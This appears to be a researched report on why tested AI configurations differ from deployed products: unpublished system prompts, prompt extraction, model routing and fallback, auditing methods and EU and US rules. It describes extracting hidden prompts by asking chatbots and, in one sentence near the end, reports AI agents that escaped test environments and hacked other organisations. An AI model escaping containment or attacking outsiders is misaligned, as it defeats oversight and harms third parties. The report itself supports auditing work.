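According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud publish no system prompts for their deployed models. Testers who run their own copy of a DeepSeek model choose its prompt, but they can't see what DeepSeek's own chat service adds.

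The institute's assessment covers each company's leading model, so it misses some of what companies publish about their coding agents. OpenAI's instructions for Codex are public, and Mistral publishes the prompts for its coding agent, Vibe. One line in the Codex instructions for GPT-5.5, quoted by Willison, forbids the model to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Codex's code also shows text that the program adds during a session. When a user sets a goal, Codex adds prompts at the end of a turn to keep the model working towards it. A tester who copied only the opening instructions would miss these prompts.

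| Company | Chat app | Coding agent | Model specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One version of the core prompt, without the tool descriptions | Not published | Published |
| OpenAI | Not published | Codex instructions public | Published |
| xAI | Templates, with no known update since December 2025 | Code and prompts public since July 2026 | None in detail |
| Mistral | Not published | Vibe prompts public | None in detail |

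Outsiders can therefore read OpenAI's system prompt for Codex but not the one for ChatGPT, and they can read part of Anthropic's system prompt for the Claude app but not the one for Claude Code.

The gap is easier to close for a coding agent, which runs on the user's computer. Testers can intercept the requests it sends to the API, as Willison and the AISI team did with Claude Code. They can copy everything the program sends, but not text that the company adds later on its servers. A chat company can put the whole prompt together on its servers, where testers can't intercept it.

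Outsiders can sometimes get a chat product's system prompt by asking for it. When OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, it said the feature ran on custom instructions written with teachers. Willison asked ChatGPT for those instructions in several ways, got the same text each time and concluded that it was probably real. He also observed that OpenAI mostly no longer seemed to be trying to keep such prompts secret, which makes it harder to see why the company doesn't publish them.

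### The case for publishing prompts and specifications

The AI Futures Project argues that companies should publish their system prompts and their model specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Editing the system prompt is the quickest way to manipulate a model, because anyone with access can change the model's behaviour within minutes. If the prompt is public, people will soon notice an instruction to promote a conspiracy theory or protect the company's owner.

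A company that wanted to influence public opinion subtly could publish an innocent system prompt and train the bias into the model. Changing a model through training often takes weeks or months and involves many people, so it is poorly suited to acting on a whim, but a patient company could do it. The AI Futures Project considers the whole training process too complicated to publish or check. It asks for the specification instead, so that outsiders can at least see which values the company is trying to instil.

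Grok's behaviour after the February incident gives this argument some support. By April 2025, Grok had stopped calling Musk and Trump major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects further training or some other hidden control. Differences in the questions or in Grok's search results might also explain the change, and reading the prompt alone could not have shown which explanation was right. When somebody called for openness about controls other than the prompt, Igor Babuschkin, then an engineer at xAI, answered "Good point".

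The AI Futures Project worries mainly about future risks. If people get more of their news and opinions from AI, a company could steer them towards its owner's views or an advertiser's products without their noticing. The group also fears that whoever controls much more capable AI systems could use them to seize power. A specification that told a model to obey the chief executive even when this broke its ethical rules would be an important warning, but only if outsiders could read it.

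Only OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed specifications, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta has promised to publish one and to report how well its models follow it.

Specifications can fall out of date just as prompts can. In 2023, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude with 58 principles. In late 2025, someone extracted a much longer document, of about 14,000 tokens, from Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used it in training. Until Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, outsiders who relied on the official text had an incomplete picture of what the company was teaching its newest model.

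A company could publish one prompt and use another. The AI Futures Project replies that companies could also lie about car emissions or the calories in food, but most don't because regulators, investors and journalists punish explicit lies more harshly than silence. It wants laws that protect and reward whistleblowers, so that an employee who knows of a secret specification has a reason to report it.

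This reply deals better with deliberate deception than with carelessness. The gap in xAI's public record in July 2025 doesn't show that anyone lied, and a threat of punishment for fraud might not have made xAI update its repository on time. Willison's automatic updates would address late updates more directly, though outsiders would still have to trust that the automatic copy was complete.

### Reasons for secrecy

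In their study of system prompts, Neumann and colleagues list several legitimate reasons to keep them confidential. Companies may want to protect their methods from competitors, prevent prompt injection, keep their rules consistent, and stop users from finding ways around safety measures.

The security concern is plausible because publishing a rule also reveals its exceptions. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 bans reproducing poems, except those first published before 1929. A reader could claim that a modern poem is from 1920. Anthropic seems to have expected this, since the prompt instructs Claude to rely on its own knowledge of the work's date rather than the user's word. This rule can still work when attackers know it, but such rules may be harder to write for weapons or cyberattacks.

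The AI Futures Project would let companies black out dangerous passages if they explain why. A specification might contain a list of secret bomb-making techniques that the model must never mention. The company could have outside experts read the list and confirm that it contains nothing else. This would protect the public, but testers who need the exact text still wouldn't have it. Companies could give external evaluators the full version in confidence, much as OpenAI has given some evaluators its models' raw reasoning.

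Secrecy also works poorly in practice. Patsakis and colleagues checked a sample of 95 prompts, covering all 62 companies, for defences against extraction and injected instructions. They found at least one defence at 35 companies, usually just an instruction not to reveal the prompt, but the prompts ended up in public collections anyway. The sample contains no prompts that stayed secret, so it can't show how often secrecy succeeds, but it does show that determined people can often obtain the text, while a researcher who accepts only official sources has to do without it.

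The same data are relevant to trade secrets. Half of the five-word sequences in a prompt for CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, also appear in the prompt for another coding agent, Cline. Prompts for browser assistants from Anthropic and the search company Perplexity overlap by 40% on the same measure. Patsakis and colleagues caution that they can't tell from this whether one company copied another or both followed a common convention. If companies do copy prompts, the worry about competitors is reasonable. But secrecy did not prevent the overlap between the browser prompts, since neither was officially released.

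A company that worries about copying could publish its behavioural rules and withhold its tool instructions, which is roughly what Anthropic does. This shows the public much of what the company wants from its model, but it is less useful to testers, because tool instructions affect when a model searches, what it cites and which actions it takes.

xAI once rejected secrecy altogether. In a post that he later deleted, Babuschkin wrote that xAI left its prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. Then, in July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the model, refused to show its prompt. Willison first took this for a change of policy, but later found that a display error might be hiding parts of the text. It was also possible that any text Grok did show came from a web search for the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4. An official copy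 of the Heavy prompt would have answered the question.

### What users want

Neumann and colleagues explained system prompts to 109 people, using real examples from Anthropic and xAI, and asked what they thought of them. Participants divided 100 points among ten possible benefits and another 100 among ten possible risks. They also rated how comfortable they were with examples of different kinds of instructions, and chose from a list of 13 values those that should guide each kind.

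The participants cared most about privacy and freedom from bias. They overwhelmingly wanted to know about the prompts and have some control over them, but what they considered meaningful control depended on what the instruction governed. For example, someone might willingly let the company set the safety rules but want to choose the tone of the answers.

With 109 people, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points even if the sample is random. Chance could easily explain small differences between kinds of instructions, but not an overwhelming majority. The explanation at the start may also have affected the answers, since people who have just learned that a company gives a chatbot hidden instructions may be especially keen to see them. Even among users who want to see a prompt, few would read 20,000 words of instructions, most of them about tools, so the main readers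 would probably be researchers, journalists and programmers such as Willison.

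## Can a tester confirm that the tested system is the deployed one?

An outside tester usually can't confirm that the tested system is the deployed one, but can often find evidence that the two differ. One model name can cover several models, settings and filters, and the company can change any of them after the test.

### One name for several models

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered more than one model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), ChatGPT sent most questions to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. A router chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Users who reached their usage limit were switched to smaller versions of these models. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users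 switched models manually, so the same question could go to different models in different weeks.

METR tested gpt-5-thinking, as Lucas Sato of METR confirmed in an online comment. He agreed that it would be good for the METR report to specify this. Testing the stronger model makes sense for a claim about dangerous capabilities, but it shows little about how ChatGPT handled easy questions. The tested model also differed from gpt-5-main in safety. On OpenAI's test of disallowed content, which imitates real conversations, gpt-5-thinking generally matched or beat its predecessor, while gpt-5-main did worse than GPT-4o in several areas.

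In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically routing users on its free and cheap Go plans to a reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. But the model behind a name still depends on the user's plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), from October 2026 "GPT-6" in the chat tab means GPT-6 Sol on most paid plans and GPT-6 Luna on the free and Go plans. GPT-6 Astra, which AISI, Apollo and others tested, runs there only when a user selects the Pro option.

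### Scores "with fallback"

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model for vetted partners. Fable 5 differs in its safeguards, which include extra classifiers for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the apps automatically send a flagged request to the latest Claude Opus model (then Opus 4.8) and notify the user. The API refuses the request unless the programmer has turned on fallback to another model.

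When fallback to a second model is on, the API response names the model that answered, but testers can still miss a switch. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that after a switch, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those replies lack the marker that normally shows a switch. When the API streams a reply piece by piece, one model can write the beginning and another the end, but the data at the start names only the first.

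A model's score can depend heavily on how the tester handles refusals. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the API often refused questions on biology and cybersecurity, so the company, which runs benchmarks, let Opus 4.8 answer them. This gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% and second place on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a newsletter article, reports that counting the refusals as failures reduced the score to 55.56% and the rank to 94th. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a reader who looked only at the index would have missed the drop on GPQA Diamond.

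Vals AI published enough detail to calculate how the next version, Fable 5.1, did on the benchmark SRE Bench with and without a fallback model, which helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% (60 tasks solved) with that help and 10.69% (28 tasks) when those 195 tasks counted as failures. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%, while 16% of the tasks with fallback were solved. The 42% is the closest to a score for Fable 5.1 itself, but the tasks that triggered no classifier may also have been easier.

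Testers need to save the name of the model behind every reply. In Claude Code, the switch to a fallback model appeared in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. AISI's testing software, Inspect, records the model automatically, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. But its fallback option works only on Anthropic's own API. If a tester runs the same script through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Inspect gives a warning and ignores the option, so the refusals stand.

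When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, it also had a safeguard that users couldn't see. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 still answered requests for help with developing advanced AI models, but Anthropic limited how useful the answers could be. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But a benchmark on training large models could consist almost entirely of such requests, and a tester would have recorded the weakened answers as the best the model could do. After criticism, Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback, which it documented on 11 June.

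### The Llama 4 entry on LMArena

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies. The score, which ranked second, came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, but many readers thought the score was for the model they could download.

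LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customized model. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the customized model often wrote long, chatty replies full of emojis. The version that Meta released ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it.

Anybody could download Llama 4 Maverick and see that its responses differed in style from the leaderboard entry's. If the model had been closed, outsiders could have compared the entry only with the company's API or app, and could not have ruled out that a different system prompt caused the difference.

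### Changes after the test

A test result can also become outdated while the model's name stays the same. On APEX-SWE, a coding benchmark from the company Mercor, the version of Fable 5 that returned in July 2026 scored 54.8%, about 10 points lower than the June version. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* attributes the drop to the new cybersecurity classifier, which sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. Nearly all the drop came from debugging tasks, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On Mercor's test of professional office work, the two versions scored nearly the same, at 43.6% and 43.3%.

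Companies announce some changes of this kind. For example, OpenAI published a note in May 2026 when it changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API without changing the model's name. Other changes are accidental, and the company may not know about them for weeks.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three server faults that made some of Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer conversations. It began on 5 August with 0.8% of requests and grew at the end of the month. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the third disrupted how the software picked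 the next token.

Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, reports that the faults lasted 56.5 hours for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and almost a month for Sonnet 4. On Amazon's cloud, the misrouting peaked at only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a tester there would probably have noticed nothing. That figure is the share of requests misrouted and does not measure how much worse the replies became. Anthropic's own evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

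The next episode concerned Claude Code, in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to changes in the product around the model:

| Change | Dates | Published effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests; no figure |
| After an hour's pause, a fault deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful, repetitive behaviour; no figure |
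| New system prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | 3% drop on one evaluation |

The API was unaffected, so anyone who tested Claude Opus 4.6 through it in those weeks would have found no decline, even though Claude Code users were complaining about the same model. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the problems at first. The prompt line had passed several weeks of internal tests, and the 3% drop appeared only when Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also hid the second fault in most sessions. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code.

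### Rebuilding a product from its published prompt

Outsiders have several ways to look for such differences, and some need the developer's help:

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Developer's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompt in an API call | How that text changes the model's answers | That the app sends this text and nothing else | The company must publish the prompt |
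| Comparison with extracted prompts | Strong evidence that the published text is incomplete or old | That the extracted copy is complete | None |
| Fixed test set, repeated over time | That behaviour has changed | The cause, or that nothing has changed | None |
| Statistical comparison of two endpoints | That they produce different text | Which part of the setup differs | Released weights to check identity; none to look for change |
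| Response data and logs | Which model and settings the company recorded | That the record is correct | Needed |
| Signed record of the configuration | That the company issued this exact description | That the description is true | Needed |

To rebuild a chat product, a tester copies the published prompt for the right model and date, fills in blanks such as the current time, and sends it as the system prompt of an API call. The tester then puts the same questions to the plain API, the rebuilt copy and the app itself, with memory and web search off and a new chat for each question. If the rebuilt copy's answers are much closer to the app's than the plain API's are, the prompt probably explains a large part of the difference between the app and the plain API.

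Anthropic found that Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and says that updates to the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat website, largely dealt with the problem. Outsiders could check that claim by running the same conversations with and without the published prompt.

The copy would still lack the tool descriptions and other text that Anthropic doesn't publish. It would also lack the app's memory, its automatic switch to another model and any filters that run only in the app. The tester would have to guess the effort level. An exact copy of Claude Code's system prompt would have contained only the last of the changes from March and April 2026.

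Testers can learn more by intercepting Claude Code's requests to the API. These include the effort level and, during the second fault, also included an instruction to discard older reasoning. A tester who saved the requests every day could have spotted all of the changes without Anthropic's help, but might not have recognized the second one as a mistake.

For a chat app, extracted prompts can supply some of the instructions missing from the published prompt. The tester asks for the hidden instructions in several new chats, keeps the sentences that recur word for word, and compares them with the published text. The tester can add a sentence that appears only in the extracted text to the rebuilt prompt. If adding it makes the rebuilt system behave more like the app, the sentence is more likely to be real. This test works best for instructions with an obvious effect, such as a ban on a particular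 phrase.

### Repeating a fixed test

A tester can also save a set of prompts, run it regularly and watch for changes. Suppose a model refuses 4 of 200 prompts in March (2%) and 12 of 200 in April (6%). A standard test compares the difference with the amount of random variation to expect:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts, and p is the refusal rate for both months together, 16 out of 400 or 4%. The difference is 0.04 and the square root is about 0.0196, so z is about 2.0. By convention, a value above 1.96 counts as significant, because chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time. Although the refusal rate tripled, the difference is barely significant. An exact calculation, which suits such small counts better, puts the probability at about 7%, which is above the 5% threshold.

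Smaller shifts would usually go unnoticed. If the two runs gave rates of 2% and 4%, z would be only about 1.2. The tester would need about 1,140 prompts in each run to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 2% to 4%. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's did at first, would affect only one or two replies in a run of 200. If the 3% drop from the Claude Code prompt meant a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks solved, the tester would need about 2,900 tasks per run to have the same chance of detecting it.

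Comparing the runs prompt by prompt can help. If the same 4 prompts were refused both times and 8 others changed from an answer to a refusal, with none changing the other way, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is 1 in 128. Some borderline prompts will change in both directions, which weakens the evidence. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A tester who checks weekly at the 5% significance level should expect two or three a year even if nothing changes.

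### Do two endpoints serve the same model?

A refusal rate discards most of the information in a reply. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method that compares the text itself. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to an API and to a trusted copy of the model and collects several replies from each. A simple program then measures how similar two replies to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which both have the same character. The replies differ from one another even when a single model wrote them all, so the method uses three averages:

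D = S_ref + S_api − 2 × S_cross

S_ref is the average similarity between two replies from the trusted copy, S_api is the average between two replies from the API, and S_cross is the average between one reply from each. If both endpoints serve the same model, the three averages should be about equal and D close to zero. For example, if the averages were 30, 34 and 28 matching characters, D would be 30 + 34 − (2 × 28) = 8. To check whether chance could explain this result, the auditor can repeatedly mix all the replies, divide them at random into two groups and recalculate D. If D almost never reaches 8 for the random groups, the endpoints differ.

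In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the method had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints produced text that differed from the output of Meta's released weights. Text from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original's about as much as text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter the output.

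The method needs a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders can get for Llama but not for Claude or GPT-6. For a closed model, the auditor can save replies from the API and compare later replies with them. This can show that the endpoint has changed, but not whether the first version was the one the company described. An auditor could also compare an app with a rebuilt copy, but a difference might come from the prompt, the tools or the model.

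If a test finds no difference between the two systems, that result applies only to the prompts used. Coding questions and general instructions exposed more of the altered Llama endpoints than Wikipedia passages did. Similarly, an audit of Fable 5 that used only Wikipedia passages would be unlikely to trigger its cybersecurity classifier, so it would miss the difference that lowered the model's score on Mercor's benchmark by 10 points.

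A dishonest provider might serve the real model most of the time and a cheaper one for the rest. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed with this in mind. It ranks a single API reply to each prompt against many replies, typically 100, from a local copy of the model. If the API serves the same model, its replies should fall evenly across all the ranks. Too many near the top or bottom suggest a different model, a modified one or an added prompt. The auditor can spread the queries over many prompts, but still needs the model's weights. If the provider substitutes another model only rarely, this test can miss it too, because most of the replies still come from the real model.

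*DiFR* (2025) uses a stricter check, in which the provider shares the seed behind its random draws. The checker can then run a trusted copy with the same draws and compare the replies token by token. Small rounding differences between computers remain, but far fewer replies count as legitimate than when the checker knows only the overall probabilities. The provider has to support shared seeds, and the checker again needs a trusted copy.

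### Logs and signed records

The developer can answer many of these questions from its logs, which can show the checkpoint, full prompt, tools, settings and any fallback for each reply. External evaluators could ask for the logs of their own test and of a random sample of live traffic, with users' messages removed, and compare the two configurations.

A signed record would make such a comparison easier to repeat. The developer's server would describe the configuration in a file and calculate the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The developer would sign the hash with a private key. An evaluator could later check whether live traffic had the same hash as the test without seeing the secret prompt. The hash would have to cover only the fixed template, because the date and the user's details change from chat to chat.

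A signature proves who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since, but a company can sign a false description or overlook a fault in its own servers. Anthropic's records for March 2026 might have correctly listed the model and prompt of Claude Code without showing the fault that deleted its reasoning. Cryptographers have developed ways to prove that a provider ran a particular model, but they can be slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a model with 68 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. Unless such proofs become much faster, an inspector will need access to a company's servers as well as its signed records to confirm what it deploys.

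## What do laws, codes and standards require?

Rules on AI testing can require a developer to do three separate things: disclose its system prompt, test its model in a realistic configuration, and give outside testers that configuration. A developer can do one without doing the others. For example, it could send a regulator its full system prompt and still run all its tests with the API's default settings.

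The European Union has the most detailed rules, and they touch on all three duties. In the United States, federal agencies can ask for system prompts when they buy AI.

### Who follows the EU Code?

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning they are among the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

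Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that describes one way to meet the Act's obligations. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations" of its own. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act. The Commission expects such a company to explain how its own measures comply, for instance by comparing them with the Code's.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the provisions on system prompts and testing. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign because it thinks the Code restricts innovation. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

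### Which system prompts must the EU see?

Under the *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in full from the Future of Life Institute, signatories send a Model Report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Measure 7.1 requires the report to specify how the company intends the model to behave. The company must list the model's principles, explain how the model should rank principles and instructions, name the topics it should refuse, and provide the system prompt.

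The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI could therefore follow the Code fully without ever publishing ChatGPT's prompt.

The report is normally due by the time the model goes on sale. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the report up to 15 business days late and submit an interim version in the meantime. The interim version doesn't have to contain the system prompt, so a product could be live for three weeks before the AI Office sees the prompt.

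The Code refers to "the system prompt" as though each model had only one. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research group GovAI, Chan (2026) argues that companies must submit the prompts for all their own systems that use the model, including websites, phone apps and the API. In one of his examples, Grok 4's chat prompt told the model to take a non-partisan view when a user demanded a partisan answer to a political question, but its API prompt did not. A regulator who saw only the API prompt would miss a measure that might reduce manipulation.

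On Chan's reading, OpenAI would have to submit any text it adds to API calls. It would probably not have to submit the prompt of a pharmacy that builds a chatbot on its model, because OpenAI can't foresee what its customers will write.

A company could defend a narrower reading because the Code uses the singular and one of its recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation) states that the chapter concerns models, not AI systems. But the same recital says that risk assessment should consider the system architecture and other software around the model, as far as the company can reasonably foresee them, because they can change how well safeguards work. Chan relies on this passage. He also points out that the AI Office can separately request a detailed description of how a company builds the model into its products, though the description might not include the exact prompt. There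 are no reports that the AI Office has settled which reading is correct.

Chan proposes four criteria for judging what a company submits:

- The specification includes all intended behaviour that could significantly affect systemic risk.
- It describes each principle in enough detail. A ban on helping to build chemical weapons, for example, should make clear whether the model may give general facts about them.
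- It explains how the model should handle serious conflicts, such as honesty against withholding dangerous information.
- It includes the system prompts for all the company's systems that use the model.

For the last criterion, Chan suggests checking for missing prompts and for signs that a submitted prompt is not in use. One sign would be that the prompt is largely inconsistent with copies outsiders have extracted. This comparison takes little effort, but Chan recognizes that extracted prompts can be unreliable. A poor copy, which the leaked prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have been, could raise a false alarm. He also recommends asking companies whether their submissions are up to date and for records of how they prevent unauthorised changes.

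The Code defines a system prompt as material that a model receives "before a user interaction begins". This definition probably covers the tool descriptions that Anthropic leaves out of its published prompts, but it may not cover text added later, such as the prompts that Codex adds during a session.

Prompts also change more often than the reports. A signatory must update its report when something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. Most prompt edits would not trigger an update. The prompt line that made Claude Code perform worse in April 2026 was live for four days, so the AI Office could easily have received accurate reports before and after that period without seeing the line.

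### Realistic tests under the EU Code

Appendix 3 of the Code covers the tests a company runs for a full risk assessment, which it must complete before release. The tests must draw out what the model can do and how it tends to behave. At a minimum, testers must match the skills of the attackers they are worried about and the model's expected use, "e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access" (scaffolding is another word for the harness). The company must consider the products it plans to build, as well as those that already use similar models.

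A signatory that plans to sell a model as a coding agent therefore can't test it with plain API calls alone. The examples don't mention the system prompt, but a test probably can't match the expected use if it leaves out instructions that strongly affect the behaviour being tested.

The Code also requires external validity, meaning that the results are a good enough guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A company can support this by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. This is close to requiring companies to report the configuration gap, but the Code lists such documentation only as an example of suitable evidence.

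In the Model Report, the company must explain how it elicited the model's abilities and compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when it is fully elicited. The company must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If those inputs include the system prompt, the AI Office can check whether the company tested with the prompt it submitted.

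After release, a company that runs its own products must monitor the model within those products. This matters because some faults, such as the one that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning, arise in the product and not in the model.

### What outside testers receive in the EU

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exemptions. One applies if the company searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone suitable. The other applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that meets certain conditions. To qualify, it must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must know of no other reason to expect materially more risk. A small model for free users could qualify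 even if far more people use it than the company's best model.

Evaluators should receive information, including the system prompt, "as appropriate" for the risk and the test method. They should also get suitable access to the model, which can include access to its reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The phrase "as appropriate" gives companies some room to withhold the prompt. A company might argue that a test of virology knowledge doesn't need it.

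The Code describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for most tests. OpenAI, which has signed the Code, says Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. That is far less time, but it doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days include designing and analysing the tests, the figure is an example, and other evaluators also tested the model.

For models already on the market, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The same exemption applies to similarly safe models. The provision doesn't mention the system prompt or the product's tools and filters, so evaluations done under it support claims about a model's abilities better than claims about a chat app.

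A signatory must not retaliate against evaluators with this access for testing or publishing if they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and order a company to reduce risks. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. The fines apply to breaches of the Act, so a company that departs from the Code can still argue that it complied in another way. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

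The European Commission's power to test models could help settle whether a submitted configuration is the real one. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarizes the detailed rules, which took effect on 10 August. When the Commission demands access to a model, its decision must specify the "technical means, tools, components, and conditions". This wording might allow the Commission to request a product's tools and filters along with the model, if the access suits the purpose of the evaluation.

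The only known enforcement so far has been requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk.

In October, the Commission revealed that it had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, "external evaluation" and monitoring of how models are used, but she did not mention system prompts (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

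Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The cases could therefore help establish whether the Act covers configurations that no customer has used.

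The AI Office also has a secure whistleblower channel, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. People who work with AI providers can use it to report a false submission, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

### System prompts in US federal contracts

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires the language models that the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into the models' answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

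The White House budget office's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies how to apply the order. It binds agencies, which must put its requirements into their contracts with vendors. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers.

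System prompts are in a second, optional group of documents, which an agency may request if it needs more assurance. The provision covers "System-level prompts that provide natural language instructions to the model" on how to respond to users, particularly when reliable information is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation". Agencies can also ask resellers about any prompts or filters they have added, which is useful because the government often buys AI through intermediaries.

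The agency sees these documents, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish them. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The rules don't apply to national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to follow them for those systems where practicable. The rules expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

An agency can also request the results and methods of a vendor's bias tests, but the memorandum doesn't require the vendor to have tested the configuration it is selling. xAI's first card for Grok 4 reported political bias only for the API. An agency that relied on such a figure to buy a chat product would need to ask which prompt the test used. The memorandum gives independent testers no right of access.

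The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) applies these rules to the department's contracts. Since May 2026, the department has required a standard clause in new contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase, though contracts for managing and operating its sites are exempt for now. On request, a contractor must provide information "sufficient to describe" the "system prompts and safety policies that materially affect model behavior". This may be weaker than a duty to hand over the exact text, because a contractor could argue that a summary is enough.

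The contractor must also give advance notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation that are likely to affect its answers. The list doesn't include system prompts. An edit to Grok's political instructions might count as a change to safety policy, but the wording is open to dispute.

The department is stricter about testing. It requires AI systems to pass checks for accuracy, bias and security before they go into use, and contractors must confirm each year that their systems still comply. These checks apply to the system the department is buying, so they should reflect its production configuration better than a vendor's general benchmark scores do. If a contractor fails to fix a breach in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or use other remedies, including termination.

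### State laws and voluntary standards

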